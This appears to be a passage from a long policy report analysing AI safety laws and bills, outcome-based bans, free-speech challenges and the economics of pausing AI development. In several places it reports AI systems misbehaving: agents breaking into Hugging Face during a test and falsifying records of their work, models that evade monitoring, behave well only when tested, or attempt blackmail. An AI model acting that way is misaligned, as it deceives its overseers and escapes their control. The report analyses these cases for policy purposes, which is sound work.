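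These figures assume unlimited computing power, and real research would stay below them. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, progress was on course for a self-sustaining acceleration without extra chips or staff, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of it happening. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast AI systems are becoming more efficient, which outsiders can hardly measure.

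To enforce such a limit, an inspector would need to know how a company divides its work between people and AI. This is possible in principle. Researchers have divided Anthropic's model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. They published only the totals, but a regulator could demand the full list. Staff could still approve an AI's proposals without reading them, and the work would officially count as human.

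The rule could also obstruct safety research. Constitutional AI is already a simple form of AI improving AI, and Leike's plan for controlling superintelligence depends on much more of it. A sensible rule would probably limit the overall share of research that AI does and exempt well-documented safety work, but the exemption would give companies a reason to label as much research as possible "safety".

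### Bans defined by their outcome

A law could avoid these technical definitions and forbid AI that could cause human extinction or escape human control. Lawyers object that a developer cannot know before training whether a model will be able to do either, and so cannot know how to obey. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it prohibits. Even if the law were valid, a developer's lawyers would argue that its model was safe, and prosecutors would struggle to prove otherwise before the harm occurred. The definition of superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar will face the same objection to the extent that it depends on what a finished system can do.

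The usual alternative is to list what is banned. The US ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, named particular guns and features and prohibited new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Because the law was precise, gun makers knew what they could sell, but the law was also easier to get around. They removed some of the listed features and went on selling very similar rifles.

Campaigners for a ban reply that a slogan does not have to contain the legal details. Legislators could state the outcome they want to prevent and have an agency maintain a list of forbidden methods and capabilities, updating it as developers found ways around it. This seems the best answer to the objection because developers would have a current list to follow and the stated purpose would guide the agency's revisions.

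Another reply is that the law already punishes people for taking unreasonable risks, even when nobody gets hurt. A driver who speeds past a school can be punished even if no child was crossing. But juries can judge that risk from common experience, while experts disagree widely about the risk from a new AI model.

A third reply is a comparison with nuclear weapons. Governments that want to stop a country from building a bomb back their rules with sanctions or force instead of relying on clever wording. This has worked partly because uranium and plutonium are hard to obtain unnoticed. If dangerous AI needs enormous training runs, inspectors might be able to track advanced chips in the same way. If a better algorithm made dangerous AI possible on ordinary hardware, they would have nothing comparable to track.

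Cohen and his co-authors propose that the regulator estimate how much compute could produce a dangerous agent and forbid long-term planning agents built with more than that amount. Developers could then check in advance whether an agent is allowed, which solves most of the problem of fair notice. However, a low estimate will stop some harmless agents, and a high one may let a dangerous agent through.

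### Regulating only the uses

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, argued during the 2024 debate over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave the technology alone. He compared the technology to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would stop making motors or make them too small to be useful.

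This principle matches how regulators already handle medical and lending software. It also spares small developers from having to predict what strangers will do with their models, and it lets researchers keep studying methods that might turn out to be safer.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk they posed, which depended largely on their use. General-purpose models have no single use to classify. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summary records that Parliament and the national governments later added a chapter on these models, which the law now regulates by capability.

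The principle is weakest where harm comes before deployment. Unlike a motor, which does nothing until somebody installs it, an agent can act while its developer is still testing it, as Hugging Face discovered. CFG adds that thieves could steal a model that a company had decided not to release because testing showed it was dangerous. Something similar happened with Meta's LLaMA, which became publicly available although Meta had intended to restrict access.

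Ng's supporters could answer that breaking into another company's computers is already illegal, whoever or whatever does it, and that the law could treat a company's own testing as a use. Liability after the event would give developers a good reason to prevent ordinary break-ins. It would do much less to prevent an irreversible loss of control, because no court could remedy that afterward. And if the law did treat testing as a use, a regulator would have to say which models a company may test, with what access and behind what barriers. The regulator would need to identify the dangerous models before anyone had sold them, so it would again have to choose among compute, capability and design as the criterion.

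## What do AI laws and bills demand when the technical means are missing?

No AI law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to show that people can control its model. The EU asks developers to reduce risk as far as they can, and three American states ask mainly for published plans and incident reports. A governor vetoed one stricter proposal, and the others have not passed. The table shows how each measure would apply to a model that nobody can show is safe.

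| Law or bill | Key words | Effect if nobody can show the model is safe | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reduce risk "in as far as technically feasible" | The company does what it can, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that "describes how" the company approaches risk | The company describes its approach and may release the model | In force |
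| California's SB 1047 | "Reasonable care"; no "unreasonable risk" | The company must decide whether a court would call the risk unreasonable | Vetoed in 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act | Benefits must "outweigh" catastrophic risk | A licensed verifier gives an opinion, and the government may suspend the model if it finds imminent danger | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court decides "without deference" | The model stays in use unless the government persuades a judge | Unpublished until it leaked |
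| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody may "develop or deploy" superintelligence | Development stops if the model meets the definition | Introduced |

### As far as technically feasible

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Under Article 9, a company must identify its system's risks and eliminate or reduce them "in as far as technically feasible" through design. It must control the risks it cannot eliminate and inform users about them.

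On its own, this phrase would excuse a company from any risk that nobody knows how to reduce. But the same article also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", whether or not anyone could have reduced it further. A company that could do nothing about a serious risk would have to keep its system off the market. This requirement is weaker for most of the listed uses, because the company makes the judgement itself and the authorities step in only if they later disagree.

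The act also requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. This is easy to provide for hiring software, because it doesn't act to prevent people from stopping it.

These duties have not started yet because the technical standards were late. EU product laws usually state a broad requirement and leave the details to standards bodies. A company that follows the resulting standard is presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible for the AI standards, missed their 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to tie the starting date to when the standards were ready, with a final deadline. The European Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates.

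| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Missing technical knowledge delayed the rule, but companies can keep selling these systems in the meantime. Under medicines law, by contrast, a new drug stays off the market until the evidence is ready. The delay to the AI rule may do little harm, because committees can probably agree on how to measure the accuracy of hiring software if they have more time. Nobody knows whether more time would produce a standard for controlling a superintelligence.

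This delay did not affect the chapter on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, though the act does not specify how far they must reduce them. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Companies that sign it promise to analyse a list of risks that includes loss of control, and to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This is the closest the EU comes to requiring assurance, but each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

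### Publishing a plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades oversight while the company uses it internally. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

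New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version does not contain the prohibition.

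Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It differs from the other two laws mainly in requiring third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The audits are annual and begin in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A developer can comply with all three laws without solving the control problem, by disclosing that its methods may fail on more capable models, following its published procedures, and reporting whatever goes wrong. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran every test it promised, but not that the tests would reveal a model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest it is being checked.

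The definitions of an incident also leave gaps. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face caused no reported death or injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The incident might qualify because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, but the company would have had grounds to dispute this.

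These laws still make some voluntary promises enforceable, because a company must keep any promise it puts in its framework. If Google's framework included its policy of not penalising a model's written reasoning, for example, Google could be fined for breaking that policy. It could drop the policy later, but would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Incident reports also give legislators evidence they would need for a stricter law.

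### Reasonable care and the veto of SB 1047

California had tried a stricter law first, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer needed a written safety protocol and the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Before releasing it, the developer had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

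Earlier versions of the bill demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which meant someone must have good grounds to believe that it would not cause a disaster. In August 2024, legislators changed the phrase to "reasonable care", which made the bill much easier to obey because care concerns the developer's conduct. Courts judge care in ordinary negligence cases by asking what a sensible person would have done, and a careful company can have an accident without breaking the law.

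Opponents of SB-1047 argued that the bill demanded things nobody knew how to do. Companies that publish their models' weights said they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Anthropic objected to rules that applied before any harm, because the industry was "still iterating to determine best practices". Its letter, quoted in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, proposed holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead. Anthropic later wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

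The objection was weak against the shutdown requirement in the final text, which covered only copies that the developer controlled, since a company can switch off its own servers. But that limit excluded the most worrying case, a model that had copied itself somewhere else. The duty of care was also feasible, since it required sensible conduct rather than success.

The objection was stronger against the ban on unreasonable risk. A developer that cannot tell whether the chance of disaster is one in a million or one in a hundred cannot predict what a court would decide. Wiener's supporters could fairly reply that such a company should hesitate before releasing the model, but they would be conceding that the bill might have stopped some releases that no one had shown to be dangerous.

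Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 on the grounds that it selected models by size and cost without considering how people used them, not because compliance was impossible. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53.

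### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

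The bill adopts much of SB 53 and adds independent verification for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This judgment would also cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

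Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. A verifier who can only estimate that chance as between 0.01% and 10% cannot tell whether the model passes. For human extinction, there is also no agreed figure for the loss.

The bill's licensing rules have the same problem. Before licensing a verifier, the Commerce Department must find that "every element" of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the required level of safety. The largest developers must hire a verifier starting one year after the department licenses the first one. If officials concluded that no existing method was adequate for loss of control, they would license nobody and the requirement would never take effect. They would more likely accept weaker evidence so that the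 system could start. Developers could keep releasing models in either case.

A separate emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending threat to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. Under the bill, the availability of a remedy "shall not be a precondition" for such an order, so the government could stop a model even if nobody knew how to make it safe. But the burden of proof would be on the government, which would first have to find that the model was dangerous.

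The bill also lets officials raise its compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not lower it. The Commerce Department would therefore need a new law to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is very different.

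Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not issue an order itself but would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

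The words "without deference" would matter a great deal, because courts normally defer to agencies when the science is uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators assume, when licensing power plants, that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. It held that judges should be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Anthropic's draft would remove that deference in a field where neither side can prove much, so the side with the burden of proof would usually lose.

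The draft is also weaker on evaluators, who could certify themselves without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

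TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson defending the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthropic also had some reason to want a judge involved, because an official with the power to suspend models could use that power to punish a company. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk. Hashim acknowledges that the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

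A court can protect companies without ruling before an order takes effect. The order could apply at once, and the government would then have to defend it before a judge within days. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this, since its emergency orders bind developers as soon as they receive them. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

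Either bill would have been hard to use to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials would have had to argue in advance that agents taking a test threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. They would also have needed to know what the agents were planning, which even OpenAI did not know.

### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for powers that go well beyond the October draft. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Amodei also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, but he opposes a general pause.

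A power to block training would close a gap in rules that apply only once a model is released. The waiting period is easier to enforce than a safety standard, because an inspector needs only the dates and a way to check what the new model is being used for. The wait would give evaluators time to look for faults before the model influenced the development of the next one.

But 90 days without a failure is very little evidence that a rare failure won't happen later. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, it gives only an even chance of another 90 days without one. The wait would work best for faults that appear quickly under close study, such as cheating on tests. It would do little to reveal a model that behaves well until it has a better opportunity to misbehave.

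Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford lawyers and resident evaluators more easily than small ones can, and Anthropic's own draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and be paid by the companies they check. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would hold back the leading companies most, including Anthropic. The charge would be more convincing if the plan also burdened developers far behind the frontier.

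### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Sanders's earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI.

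The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies building advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

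The new agency would have a scientific advisory board and monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

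The length of the pause would depend on the government. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, and Congress could refuse to fund it, so either could make the temporary pause indefinite. Companies could not end the pause through their own work, just as they cannot end California's nuclear ban. Once the pause ended, the department would still have to decide what evidence to require for a charter.

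The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that development is safe and the public supports it. The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill has no such condition, so a company that solved the control problem would have to ask Congress for a new law.

### Does the ban already cover existing models?

The definition in the sponsors' first summary probably covered some models already on sale. It included any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The leading models of 2026 do many kinds of written work at least as well as most people. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI's president said the company's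 new Astra model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning.

The bill as introduced is narrower. Stan reports that a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. People could still disagree about which humans to use for the comparison. A leading model may well beat the average adult on most written tasks, because few people know much law, medicine and mathematics at once. It is less likely to beat a competent professional in most fields, particularly on long projects with unclear instructions. The result also depends on how domains are divided. Someone who split mathematics into fifty subjects and counted management as one would get a different answer from someone who did the reverse.

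A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for this ability directly, so a court would have to rely on indirect evidence and expert opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that systems up to late 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control.

A third provision may reach further than the other two. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's agents falsified records of their work during the Hugging Face attack, so an existing model probably already meets the deception criterion. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for. The list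 is a sensible reason for closer inspection, but banning every system that fits it could outlaw most leading models, which would be hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

A definition meant to cover future machines needs to name the group they are compared with and specify a fixed set of tasks, especially when a mistake could lead to prison. Congress could leave the details to the new department.

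### Prospects after the November elections

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill, but it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress in September, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse then, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

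The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. But President Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Some people worried about AI also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

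A permanent ban therefore looks unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A bill like the FRONTIER Act has better prospects, because that act already has sponsors from both parties and would give companies a single national standard in return for more oversight.

### Model code and free speech

Developers would probably challenge a strict law under the First Amendment, which protects speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the government could restrict the program because of its function if the restriction served an important purpose and did not burden much more speech than necessary.

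Nobody can read a model's weights as an argument or idea, so courts would have good reason to treat them more like the DVD program than like a textbook, though the question is largely untested. Courts might then uphold a rule against publishing a dangerous model's weights if the government had solid evidence of the danger. A rule based on what a model says about politics would be harder to defend.

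Limits on training are further from speech, because they restrict what a company does with its computers. Developers could still argue that such limits restrict the means of producing speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A training limit aimed at catastrophic risk is easier to justify than a special tax on the press, but if it applied to only two or three companies, they would have reason to compare it to the Minnesota tax.

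Even disclosure laws may face legal challenges. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court reasoned that the state was making them express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI company could object in the same way to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. That objection would be much weaker against a duty to report a factual event, such as a model escaping from a test.

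## Would restrictions speed up or slow down the search for a solution?

Even a restriction that passed Congress and survived in court could delay the discovery of a way to control advanced AI. Its effect would depend mostly on whether safety research kept advancing while it was in force. A rule that held back the next generation of models but let researchers study the current one would probably help. A ban on building anything close to a superintelligence might stop the experiments that could show it was safe to lift the ban.

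### What safety researchers would gain and lose

Extra time is useful in itself. Anthropic's researchers took about a year to find a remedy after discovering the blackmail problem, and the company released newer models in the meantime. On a slower schedule, they could have tested the remedy more thoroughly before moving on to the next model.

A restriction could also attract money to safety research. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, estimated in a 2025 debate that leading AI companies spend perhaps 1% of their budgets on safety. Drug companies spend a much larger share on trials, he said, because the first company to meet the standard makes a lot of money (Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). The deadlines that put catalytic converters in American cars worked similarly. But drug companies know what a successful trial looks like, while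 an AI company that had to prove it could control its system would not know what counts as proof, and might spend much of the money on whatever seemed likely to persuade the regulator.

Restrictions could slow the search mainly because researchers need capable models to study. Language models in 2020 could not hide a plan in their reasoning or organise hundreds of other agents, so nobody could study those behaviours in them. If a law had frozen AI at that level, safety researchers would have spent the following years on the faults of much weaker systems.

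Another danger is what researchers call an overhang, in which chips and better training methods accumulate during a pause and developers use them all at once when it ends. Suppose a law caps the size of training runs for three years. If available computing power kept growing fivefold a year and training methods became three times as efficient each year, the first run after the cap could use the equivalent of 125 × 27 = 3,375 times as much computing power as the last run before it. That is probably too high, since companies that cannot train bigger models have less reason to buy chips. But even if computing power doubled each year, the jump would be 216-fold. Developers would skip the intermediate models in which they might have noticed a problem.

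A regulator could prevent a sudden jump by raising the cap in steps, but it could not easily stop people from inventing better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can enforce it.

### When delay pays

A simple calculation, with invented figures for illustration, shows how much depends on the pace of safety research. Suppose a developer could launch a superintelligence today with a 10% risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value. Safety research lowers the risk at a rate *r*, so after *T* years it is 0.10 × *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>. Each year of waiting costs 1% of the total value at stake, because people die or go without the benefits in the meantime. Further delay pays as long as

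0.10 × *r* × *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup> > 0.01

With *r* = 0.2, the risk falls by about 18% a year. The left side starts at 0.02 and falls to 0.01 after about 3.5 years, which is the best time to launch. With *r* = 0.05, the left side starts at 0.005, already below 0.01, so launching immediately is best.

| Rate of safety progress (*r*) | Best delay | Risk at launch | Net gain from waiting, as a share of total value |
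|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 10% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 2% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 1% | 6.7% |

Faster progress on safety makes waiting more valuable, but it does not always justify a longer wait, because the risk soon becomes small. Bostrom finds the same pattern in more detailed models, where delays are longest when progress is fairly slow but still useful.

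A restriction can also change *r*. Suppose legislators impose a pause of 3.5 years because they expect *r* to be 0.2, but the pause cuts researchers off from the models they need and *r* falls to 0.05. The risk at the end of the pause is 8.4%. The pause has then lost 3.5% of the total value to remove 1.6 percentage points of risk, so an immediate launch would have been better.

The best delay also depends on how much value is lost by waiting. If a year's delay reduced the total value by only 0.1%, the best delay at *r* = 0.05 would be 32 years instead of none.

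### Learning from use or from the laboratory

Economists have studied a similar choice for technologies whose harms are uncertain. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) found that a regulator who can discover harms only by letting people use a technology should generally allow faster adoption. He was responding partly to a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

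To see why, suppose a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year but has a 35% chance of also doing hidden damage worth 30 a year. Its average value is 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5, so a regulator that expected to learn nothing more would reject it. But if the damage exists, a year of full use is certain to reveal it, and a year of half-scale use has a 50% chance of doing so. The table gives the average value over two years, assuming the regulator acts on what it learns in the first.

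| Adoption in the first year | If adoption can be reversed | If adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 2.75 | 1 |
| Full | 6 | −1 |

Full adoption loses 0.5 on average in the first year. If the regulator can then withdraw a harmful product, the second year gains 6.5 on average, because there is a 65% chance that the technology is harmless. If nobody can withdraw it, full adoption loses an average of 0.5 each year, though a half-scale trial is still worthwhile.

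The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman recommended slower adoption in a 2023 paper, particularly when adoption cannot be undone. Gans traces the difference to their assumption of what he calls "lab learning", in which regulators learn about harm over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the example above, if a laboratory had an even chance of finding the damage within a year, waiting would be worth 3, which is more than either kind of irreversible adoption but less than full adoption that a regulator can reverse.

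Gans's argument is persuasive for the harms he had in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which governments can often reduce after they appear. It applies poorly to a loss of control because that might be irreversible, and because his model assumes that "no news is good news". An AI system that behaved well until it had a better opportunity to misbehave would produce no news until then. Regulators worried about losing control therefore have to rely on lab learning, and a delay helps them only if laboratories can produce the evidence.

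Gans also wants governments to fund several approaches to building AI. Companies and scientists tend to concentrate on whichever approach is ahead, so if a regulator discovers that it causes serious harm, there may be no alternative ready. More money for assistance games or Scientist AI would address this without restricting anyone.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause late in development

Bostrom counts only the lives of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400. If the chance that a launch kills everyone is *x*, launching now gives them longer lives on average than never launching whenever

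(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That threshold is so high almost entirely because of the assumed 1,400 years. If a launch added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and allowing for that reluctance lengthens his recommended delays.

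About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of everyone alive and close to the 1% annual loss in the earlier calculation. Someone who also counts future generations would put the loss from a year's delay far lower, since a year is a tiny fraction of a future that might last millions of years. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that this view can justify very long delays if they reduce the risk of extinction. So people who agree about the technical facts may still disagree about a pause because they disagree about whose lives count.

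A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that the calculation was only one part of his more complicated overall view.

Bostrom's paper is more useful on when to pause. He expects only moderate safety progress until researchers have the system they need to make safe. They can then study it directly and use its abilities in their work, so he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps another year of fast progress, and much slower gains after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then wait between a few months and a few years before using it widely.

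He would also base the launch date on test results. In his model, tests can usually identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system that keeps passing is launched early, while one that keeps failing is delayed for a long time.

This plan assumes that researchers can study the finished system safely and trust what they observe. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and a more capable agent might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. If the danger begins in the laboratory, the pause has to start before anyone builds the system, which would forgo the burst of progress Bostrom expects. His prediction is a guess. Safety researchers have learned something new from each generation of models, but the written reasoning of the newest models reveals less of what they are planning.

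Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire besides creating an overhang. People who see no benefit from an early pause may refuse a later one that they need. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. A pause in one country might push development into another, such as China.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

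In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tegmark defended it against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Ball argued that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating, and that they would have to build at least large parts of one and study it under constraints. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, and Ball thought such a monopoly would be dangerous in its own right. His worst scenario was a tyranny in which a few people controlled the technology, and he thought licensing would make it more likely.

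Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence or tell anyone how to study it. Companies would have to make a quantitative safety case to independent experts, as drug companies do. A company that could not show its system was controllable would have to come back when it could. In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a fuller transcript, he said he thought nobody could yet make this case for a superintelligence. A 20-year wait would be "just fine" with him, because companies could meanwhile build controllable tools such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

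This specifies who would have to produce the evidence, but only partly how they could. A drug company may make a new drug and study it in animals, then in small groups of people, long before it can sell any. The Statement would prohibit development, a much earlier stage than sale. Tegmark took both positions in the debate, asking at one point only for a safety case before launch and saying at another that nobody should be allowed to build a superintelligence until people can control it.

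Scientists could still learn something without building a forbidden system. Tegmark described a study with three MIT students of a popular plan for control, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in a chain. In their most optimistic scenario, the plan failed 92% of the time. Research like this can produce agreement that a plan is bad, but agreement that a plan is good would be harder to reach, because people would have to trust that results from weaker systems still held for a much stronger one. They would be most likely to agree on a design whose safety follows from an argument they can check, which guaranteed safe AI is meant to provide. For a large trained network, agreement would probably require experiments on systems close to the forbidden level. A workable ban would have to permit those experiments under supervision, and Ball would still object to the power this gave the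 supervisors.

Public support is a separate obstacle that safety research may not remove. Tegmark said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed mainly out of concern about losing control, while others signed because they feared economic dependence or a loss of human dignity. Proof that the machines can be controlled would not satisfy someone who objects to them doing all the paid work. Tegmark said the wording was deliberately vague, to create the political will for experts to draft a law. That is reasonable for a campaign, but a statute would have to specify what a developer must do to end the ban.

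Ball also doubted that a regulator could limit itself to extinction risk. He expected groups threatened by AI to use any licensing power to block useful systems that might eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to start with a single light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

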